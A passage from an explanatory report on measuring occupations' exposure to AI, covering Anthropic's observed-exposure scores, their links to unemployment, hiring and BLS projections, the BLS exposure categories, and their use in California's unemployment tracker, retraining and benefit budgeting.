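| Enter applications in the register | 40% | Yes | Too little | 0 |
| Draft standard letters | 20% | Yes | Augmentation | 10% |
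| Answer routine questions by email | 20% | Yes | Automation | 20% |
| Settle disputes with applicants | 10% | Yes | Too little | 0 |
| Inspect building sites | 10% | No | | 0 |
| Total | | 90% | | 30% |

Computer programmers have the highest observed exposure, at 75%, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers are at 67%. About 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, are in occupations with no coverage. Massenkoff and McCrory acknowledge that every step involves a judgement call, but report that other reasonable choices produce almost the same ranking of occupations.

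Language models could speed up 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but observed use of Claude covers only 33%. Massenkoff and McCrory conclude that AI is far from reaching its theoretical capability.

Part of that gap comes from the formula. If people used Claude for every feasible task in these occupations, but always as an assistant, coverage would still be only 47%. Coverage also leaves out work that people do with ChatGPT or Copilot. But part of the gap exists because people don't use AI for some tasks it could do. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no one using Claude for it, perhaps because of legal limits or the need for a person to check. Demirer and colleagues found that 93% of occupations have at least one exposed task, while only 64% have a task recorded in Anthropic's data as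 done with AI.

Anthropic is measuring the effects of its own product and has an interest in how the public sees them. It has published the scores for tasks and occupations, so other researchers can test them against employment data, but they cannot check the underlying conversations.

### Unemployment and hiring

Massenkoff and McCrory used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% with none. Since ChatGPT's release, unemployment in the exposed group has risen very slightly relative to the unexposed group, but the increase is indistinguishable from zero. The result was similar when they moved the cut-off for high exposure or used unemployment benefit records.

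They estimate that their method could detect a relative rise of about 1 percentage point. If displaced workers find new jobs after three months, as the previous section assumed, AI would have to eliminate about 8% of exposed jobs over two years to cause a rise that large. The result rules out a collapse in white-collar employment but is compatible with the rise in unemployment that Kaymak found, if that rise was small.

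For young workers, the researchers looked at hiring instead, because someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation in the survey. They counted people aged 22 to 25 who reported a job they had not had the month before. About 2% a month started a job in an occupation with no exposure, and this rate held steady. From 2024, fewer started jobs in the most exposed occupations. Over the period since ChatGPT's release, the job-finding rate in those occupations averaged 14% below its 2022 level. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

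The 14% is only just statistically significant. It is somewhat more credible than most borderline results, because the payroll study had already pointed to this age group and Massenkoff and McCrory found the same pattern in different data. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to university. The first version of the chart also had the two groups' labels swapped, so readers may have drawn the opposite conclusion. Anthropic corrected it three days after publication, according to the technology news site TechInformed.

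### Agreement with official projections

Massenkoff and McCrory compared observed exposure with BLS employment projections for 2024 to 2034 as evidence that it measures something relevant to jobs. Projected growth is 0.6 points lower for every 10 percentage points of additional coverage. The 2023 score alone shows no such relationship. They say the comparison provides "some validation", although the relationship is slight.

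Agreement with the BLS projections is weak validation, because the projections are themselves forecasts of employment in 2034. BLS analysts also follow news about which jobs use AI, so the scores and projections may agree because they draw on the same information. The relationship is also small compared with the usual errors in BLS projections. It implies that an occupation with the programmers' 75% coverage would grow 4.5 percentage points less over ten years than one with no coverage, while the BLS projection for programmers for 2008–18 was wrong by 38 points.

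Yin and Ogut repeated the comparison with other measures of AI use. The table shows how projected ten-year growth changes when a measure rises by one standard deviation.

| Measure | Change in projected growth |
|---|---|
| Observed exposure | −0.70 points |
| Microsoft Copilot | −1.50 points |
| ChatGPT conversations | +1.74 points |
| AI use at work, as reported by workers | +1.67 points |

The measures are built differently, so they need not match exactly. But if agreement with BLS validates observed exposure, the same standard counts against the worker survey, which is the most direct measure of the four. A better test would be to keep the 2026 scores fixed and see whether they improve on BLS's projections once actual employment figures are available.

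### Platform users and the workforce

People who use Claude are not a representative sample of workers. Computer and mathematical occupations employ 3.4% of US workers, but their tasks account for 32% of conversations in Claude's consumer app and 52% of business use. Food preparation accounts for 8.8% of employment and 0.7% of conversations.

Yin and Ogut propose a correction. They first calculate how over-represented each occupation is:

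representation = share of conversations / share of employment

They then divide the occupation's exposure score by its representation. With the figures for broad groups, computer occupations have a representation of 32 / 3.4, or about 9.4, so the correction would cut their scores to about a ninth. It would multiply the scores of food preparation workers by more than twelve.

The correction weakens the results considerably. Using a census survey of US workers from 2015 to 2024, Yin and Ogut estimated that one standard deviation more observed exposure lowered employment after 2022 by 0.14 percentage points. Correcting the score shrank this effect by 93%, to 0.01 points. For Microsoft's score, which is based on users who more closely resemble the workforce, the effect fell by 42%, from 0.19 to 0.11 points, and remained statistically significant. The correction also reduced the link between observed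 exposure and BLS projections from 0.70 to 0.38 points.

The correction probably removes too much, so this result does not show that the true effect is close to zero. Programmers may be over-represented partly because Claude is especially useful for programming, which an exposure score should reflect. Yin and Ogut acknowledge that if a score consisted only of conversation shares, their correction would turn it into a measure of how many people each occupation employs. After the correction, the most exposed occupations are customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers, all very large occupations.

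People also use Claude for tasks outside their own occupations. In Anthropic's 2026 survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 23% of respondents were managers, but only 4% of sessions involved management tasks. A manager who uses Claude to write code adds to the measured exposure of programmers, so the records cannot show how much of the use attributed to an occupation comes from people who work in it.

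Yin and Ogut's more convincing evidence comes from changing only the records of AI use. Higher exposure went with lower employment when they used records from Claude's consumer app, but records of business use from the same months gave positive estimates that were indistinguishable from zero. The estimated fall in employment also grew from 0.12 to 0.22 points between the first and latest releases of the consumer data, although the method and employment figures were the same. For six of the ten scores they tried, employment in more and less exposed occupations had already been diverging before 2022. None of the estimates is a reliable measure of AI's effect on employment, with or without the correction.

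### Whether exposure predicts AI use

Ratings of what AI could do have predicted fairly well where people would use it. The employment-weighted correlation between Microsoft's applicability score and the human ratings in the 2023 language-model score is 0.73. Eloundou and colleagues published those ratings before the Copilot conversations took place, so this comparison is closer to a real forecast than most tests of the scores against employment. However, the Microsoft score measures which activities people use Copilot for, not which workers use it.

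Henseke and colleagues tested an exposure score against a British survey in which about 5,700 workers reported whether they used AI software at work. Workers three quarters of the way up the exposure ranking were 22.6 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar workers a quarter of the way up. The difference was still 15.4 points after the researchers controlled for nine other exposure scores. The score did not predict the use of automated machinery, as expected of a language-model score.

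AI use also spread in the order the ranking implied. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, it rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, but did not rise in the least exposed fifth, where it was below 10%.

The British ratings are less of a forecast than Microsoft's comparison because they come from models released in 2024 or later, after people had begun using AI at work. Henseke and colleagues add that workers may rely on the same public discussion when deciding whether their software counts as AI.

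In an earlier version of the US survey study by Bick and colleagues, exposure scores accounted for only about half of the variation in AI use across workers. People doing very similar work often differ in whether they use AI. According to the St. Louis Fed's summary of the study, more than 80% of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40% have at least half using it.

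Scores built from conversations with AI are not clearly better. Yin and Ogut found that none of them had a correlation above 0.41 with the AI use workers reported in the same US survey. Conversation records may still be more useful than surveys for showing which tasks active users bring to AI, because surveys are too small to cover thousands of tasks.

### Tasks changing within jobs

If people use AI for part of their work, the mix of tasks in their jobs should eventually change. Henseke and colleagues found no sign of this in British survey data up to early 2024. The average worker's exposure rank rose by 4.5 percentile points between 2017 and 2023–24, but almost all of that came from growth in exposed occupations. Within occupations, the mix of tasks was no more exposed than before. The survey covered tasks that take up only about a third of working time and ended before AI use became common,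 so it could have missed smaller or later changes.

In a 2026 Census Bureau survey, 66% of the US firms that reported any effect of AI on their workers' tasks said that it only helped people do them, according to TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT*. Nearly 65% of the firms whose employees used generative AI for work tasks limited it to one to three types of task. These figures can be consistent with the high share of automation in Claude's business use because the survey counts firms, while Anthropic counts uses. A few firms that send Claude millions of automated requests can dominate Anthropic's figure without affecting the survey much.

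Workers may also take on tasks from other occupations, as managers' use of Claude for other work suggests. OpenAI's *Work at the frontier* notes that most studies of AI exposure assume each worker has a fixed set of tasks. When AI lets a marketing manager write a simple program, that assumption is wrong for the manager and perhaps for the programmer who would otherwise have written it.

The largest reported changes are at Anthropic itself. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees now spend time building tools to monitor the agents. Junior positions make up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring, and hiring managers emphasise judgement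 and autonomy more than technical expertise.

Anthropic is an extreme case because few other employers use AI so heavily, and again the company is studying itself. A company that builds AI may also hire fewer junior engineers for reasons that do not apply to a bank or a hospital. Still, its staff spend time supervising agents, which is a real case of the new oversight work in Gans's radiologist example.

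## The US government's AI exposure categories and the use of scores in policy

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released its own exposure ratings alongside its employment projections for 2025–35. They place each of 831 occupations in one of four categories of AI exposure: low, moderate, high or very high. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that staff combined five existing scores rather than rating tasks themselves, mainly to help people plan their careers.

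### How BLS built the categories

Three of the five scores rate what AI could do in theory: AI Occupational Exposure, the 2023 language-model score, and a score by Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 apply the 2023 approach. The other two, Anthropic's observed exposure and Microsoft's applicability score, draw on records of AI use. BLS combined them in four steps:

1. Convert each score into a percentile rank, the share of occupations with a strictly lower score. The 2023 score has six versions, so BLS ranked all six and took the median.
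2. Estimate missing ranks from the other sources and the occupation's broad group. This affected 211 of 4,155 ranks.
3. Take the median of the three theoretical ranks and, separately, of the two usage ranks.
4. Use a clustering algorithm to sort occupations with similar pairs of medians into four categories.

Here is how customer service representatives might go through these steps, with invented ranks:

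| Source | Rank | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Occupational Exposure | 0.78 | |
| 2023 language-model score | 0.84 | |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | 0.90 | Theoretical: 0.84 |
| Anthropic | 0.99 | |
| Microsoft | 0.93 | Usage: 0.96 |

The algorithm would group them with other occupations that rank near the top on both medians. In the real data, customer service representatives are one of 206 occupations with very high exposure, according to TechInformed. These 206 make up about a quarter of all occupations.

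### What a category does not mean

BLS states that the categories are not forecasts of employment, pay or productivity, or estimates of how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it. The categories do not distinguish automation from augmentation, and low exposure does not mean that a job is safe.

BLS's own projections show why these warnings matter. Web developers are also in the very high category, but BLS projects that their employment will grow by nearly 4% by 2035, while customer service employment falls by 5%. It projects that total employment will grow by 3.5%, according to Fortune (2026). A student who avoided every occupation in the very high category would therefore rule out one that BLS expects to grow about as fast as total employment.

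BLS notes that the theoretical scores behind the categories assume AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023, and that the usage records may mostly reflect early adopters.

### What ranks leave out

Ranks put the five scores on a common scale, but they don't show how far apart occupations score. Anthropic's observed exposure, for example, is zero for many occupations, which all get a rank of 0. If 30% of occupations were at zero, the next occupation would get a rank of 0.30, even if people used Claude for only 1% of its work.

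Ranks also cannot show progress in AI. If every occupation's exposure doubled, all the ranks would stay the same, and so would the categories.

A low usage rank might mean that AI cannot do the work or that employers have not tried it yet. A training agency would want to know which, but merging theoretical and usage ranks into a single category also hides this difference. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that usage can severely understate what AI can do in sectors where organisations are slow to adopt it.

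### Errors that the sources share

Combining scores works best when their errors are unrelated, because one source's overestimate can then offset another's underestimate. But three of the five BLS sources depend on the 2023 approach of Eloundou and colleagues. Eisfeldt and colleagues applied it with a different model, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it as feasible. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), a study of working conditions and AI exposure, similarly says that one score cannot serve as independent evidence of adoption because it mixes usage with theoretical ratings.

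Taking the median does not solve this problem. The median of three numbers lies between any two of them, so an occupation's theoretical median always lies between its ranks on the two scores that use the 2023 approach. Suppose both scores rank mediators too high, at 0.80 and 0.85, because their instructions treat negotiation as something software could handle. The median would be at least 0.80, even if AI Occupational Exposure ranked mediators at 0.20.

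The median protects against a mistake in any one source. But, as BLS acknowledges, all five sources treat an occupation as a collection of separate tasks, abilities or activities. Combining them therefore cannot show how one part of a job depends on another.

### How AI enters the employment projections

BLS accounts for AI in its employment projections separately from the exposure categories, by researching individual occupations. According to BLS's *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, analysts used AI Occupational Exposure, and later the 2023 score, to choose which occupations to research. For each one, they consider whether AI will replace workers, make them more productive or increase demand for what they produce. If the evidence is convincing, they adjust the occupation's projected share of employment in each industry. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*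 adds that this research covers AI agents and image generation, which most of the sources behind the categories leave out.

Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, describe the reasoning for several occupations:

| Occupation | BLS's reasoning | Projected growth, 2023–33 |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | AI helps write code, but cheaper software and new AI systems raise demand | +17.9% |
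| Personal financial advisers | Automated advice competes with them, but an ageing population prefers human advisers | +17.1% |
| Lawyers | AI speeds up document work, but lawyers must check it and clients still want advice | +5.2% |
| Credit analysts | AI can do the core of the job, combining financial data into a rating | −3.9% |
| Car damage appraisers | AI can estimate damage from photographs | −9.2% |
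| All occupations | | +4.0% |

These case studies account for demand, which exposure scores omit. But they rely on analysts' judgement, and BLS is cautious about making adjustments. When digital cameras were replacing film, but before the historical data showed any decline in jobs, BLS projected that employment of photographic process workers would fall by 23.6% between 2004 and 2014. It fell by 67%, nearly three times as much.

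The scores may agree with BLS's projections partly because they help BLS choose which occupations to research. This is another weakness in Massenkoff and McCrory's use of the projections to validate observed exposure. The effect may be small, though, since the 2023 score alone had no such relationship with the projections.

Oregon's long-term projections also follow the BLS approach, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Jobs Most Likely to Be Affected by Artificial Intelligence in Oregon*.

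### How scores spread into policy

Lund and colleagues traced how researchers and policy organisations have used Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 score, which was based on whether a language model could speed up particular tasks. Policymakers now use the score to judge which workers need protection and which regions are at risk, often without the original warnings.

For example, Lund and colleagues classify a 2026 Brookings report on career pathways by Heck, Muro and colleagues as relying on the 2023 score indirectly, because it cites only later studies that build on the score. Readers of the report would have to look up those studies to learn where the ratings came from, and then read the original paper to find its warnings.

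Another example is Serôdio's 2026 report on the British labour market, which uses the score as one of four exposure measures. Serôdio had to convert American occupation codes into British ones, which assumes that the matched occupations involve similar work, but acknowledged this limitation, as Humlum and Vestergaard did in their Danish study. The review shows convincingly that the score is widely used, but it is weaker evidence of how often authors omit the caveats, because it relies on a selection of studies rather than a systematic count.

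News coverage can also treat a list of exposed occupations as a measure of job loss. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reported that employment in 18 occupations that BLS had flagged as exposed to AI fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8%. These occupations had about 10 million jobs, so the net loss was only about 20,000, although some occupations lost far more. The comparison cannot show how many of the lost jobs would have disappeared without AI.

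The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, advises governments that exposure measures "should not be used to forecast job losses". The ILO's *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026) recommends treating the measures as early warnings that an occupation's tasks may change, and combining them with data on employment, pay, job changes and AI adoption.

The ILO also warns that a low score can be misleading. Typewriter mechanics lost their jobs because computers replaced typewriters, not because machines took over the repairs. A score based on the mechanics' tasks would not have reflected that threat.

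Even this brief is inconsistent about what scores can do. Its introduction says exposure measures help forecast automation risks and set priorities for retraining, but its summary says they cannot predict retraining needs. Three policy decisions show what a score can contribute and what other information officials need.

### Where to monitor

California monitors unemployment benefit claims by AI exposure. Its Employment Development Department (EDD) launched a public tracker in July 2026 with the California Policy Lab, a research centre at the University of California. Claimants report their last occupation, and the tracker assigns it two scores, the 2023 score and one based on Claude use. An occupation counts as highly exposed on a given score if it ranks in the top quarter.

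Officials can use the scores to decide which occupations to watch, but the results depend on which score they use. In the October 2026 data, the California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) shows about 49,800 new claims a month from highly exposed occupations when exposure is measured with the 2023 score, and 64,500 with the Claude score.

Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from workers in exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among graduates in these occupations and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Hyman and colleagues caution that technology firms were also cutting back after rapid hiring during the pandemic, so AI may not be the cause.

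The tracker showed clear increases in claims after the large layoffs that the researchers considered most plausibly linked to AI. This suggests that it can detect layoffs of exposed workers, but it does not show that AI caused those layoffs.

It would probably miss the effects that have more evidence behind them. Young people who never get a first job usually cannot claim benefits, and self-employed workers are not covered either. If unemployed people take longer to find work, as Kaymak found, the number of new claims may not rise. Officials would also need data on hiring by age and on how long people stay on benefits. They would need employment figures because a growing occupation will tend to produce more claims even if each worker's risk stays the same.

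Watching many groups also produces false alarms. The tracker divides California into 14 regions. If each region independently had a 5% chance of showing an unusual rise by luck, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%. Lund and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which signals should trigger which response, which would make it harder to overreact to a chance result.

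### Whom to offer retraining

The California Labor and Workforce Development Agency's *Introducing The Nation’s First AI-Unemployment Tracker* (2026) says the tracker can help identify where workers may most need retraining and other support. California's Employment Development Department plans to combine state employment data with exposure measures such as the new BLS categories.

A retraining programme can use exposure scores to list occupations whose tasks may change, but the scores do not show which workers would be worst off if they lost their jobs. Lund and colleagues cite research by Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, who found that highly exposed workers tend to have more savings and more transferable skills. Offering retraining places in order of exposure could therefore favour people who need the least help.

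Suppose an agency has one training place and two candidates, with these invented figures:

| | Exposure score | Chance of losing the job | Earnings lost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.7 | 5% | $10,000 | $500 |
| Office clerk | 0.5 | 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 |

If the training would help both equally, the clerk should get the place despite the lower score. To decide, the agency needs estimates of job loss, evidence on how displaced workers fare, and results from earlier training programmes.

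The choice of score could also determine which income groups get help. The ILO reports a correlation with pay of −0.56 for Frey and Osborne's score and +0.42 for the 2023 language-model score. An agency would mostly select low-paid workers if it used the older score, and would tend to select better-paid ones if it used the newer score.

Officials must also decide which jobs to train people for. The ILO notes that highly exposed occupations share many skills, so the easiest move for a displaced worker may be into another exposed job. Officials can use exposure scores to identify such moves before paying for the training, but they would still need local vacancy data to find out whether employers are hiring in the alternatives.

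An agency can avoid some of this uncertainty by offering training after people lose their jobs, when it no longer has to predict who will be displaced. But workers then lose the chance to prepare while they are still earning.

### How much to budget for unemployment benefits

Budgeting requires the most information beyond the exposure score. California pays eligible unemployed workers half their previous weekly earnings, up to $450 a week, for up to 26 weeks. One claim can therefore cost at most $11,700, and everyone who earned more than $900 a week gets the same weekly amount.

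The additional cost of layoffs is:

extra cost = exposed workers × extra share laid off × share who claim × weeks on benefits × weekly benefit

Suppose a state has 1 million workers in highly exposed occupations. Of those laid off, 60% claim benefits, for an average of 15 weeks at $400 a week. Another 40,000 people a year from these occupations would claim benefits anyway.

| What happens | Calculation | Extra cost in a year |
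|---|---|---|
| Employers leave vacancies unfilled but lay nobody off, and searches take no longer | | None |
| Employers lay off an extra 1% | 10,000 × 0.6 × 15 × $400 | $36 million |
| Employers lay off an extra 5% | 50,000 × 0.6 × 15 × $400 | $180 million |
| Existing claimants take four weeks longer to find work | 40,000 × 4 × $400 | $64 million |

The exposure scores are the same in all four cases. In this example, longer job searches cost more than laying off an extra 1% of exposed workers, so a budget based only on forecast layoffs could be too small even if the forecast was right.

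BLS projections do not supply the missing figures either. BLS projects 141,800 fewer customer service jobs by 2035, but employers could make that reduction largely by not replacing people who leave. To set a budget, officials need recent data on layoffs, claims and the length of job searches, plus several scenarios for how these might change.

The number of exposed workers is the only figure in the formula that comes from the score, and even that number is uncertain because it depends on how heavily the score weights tasks that need added software.
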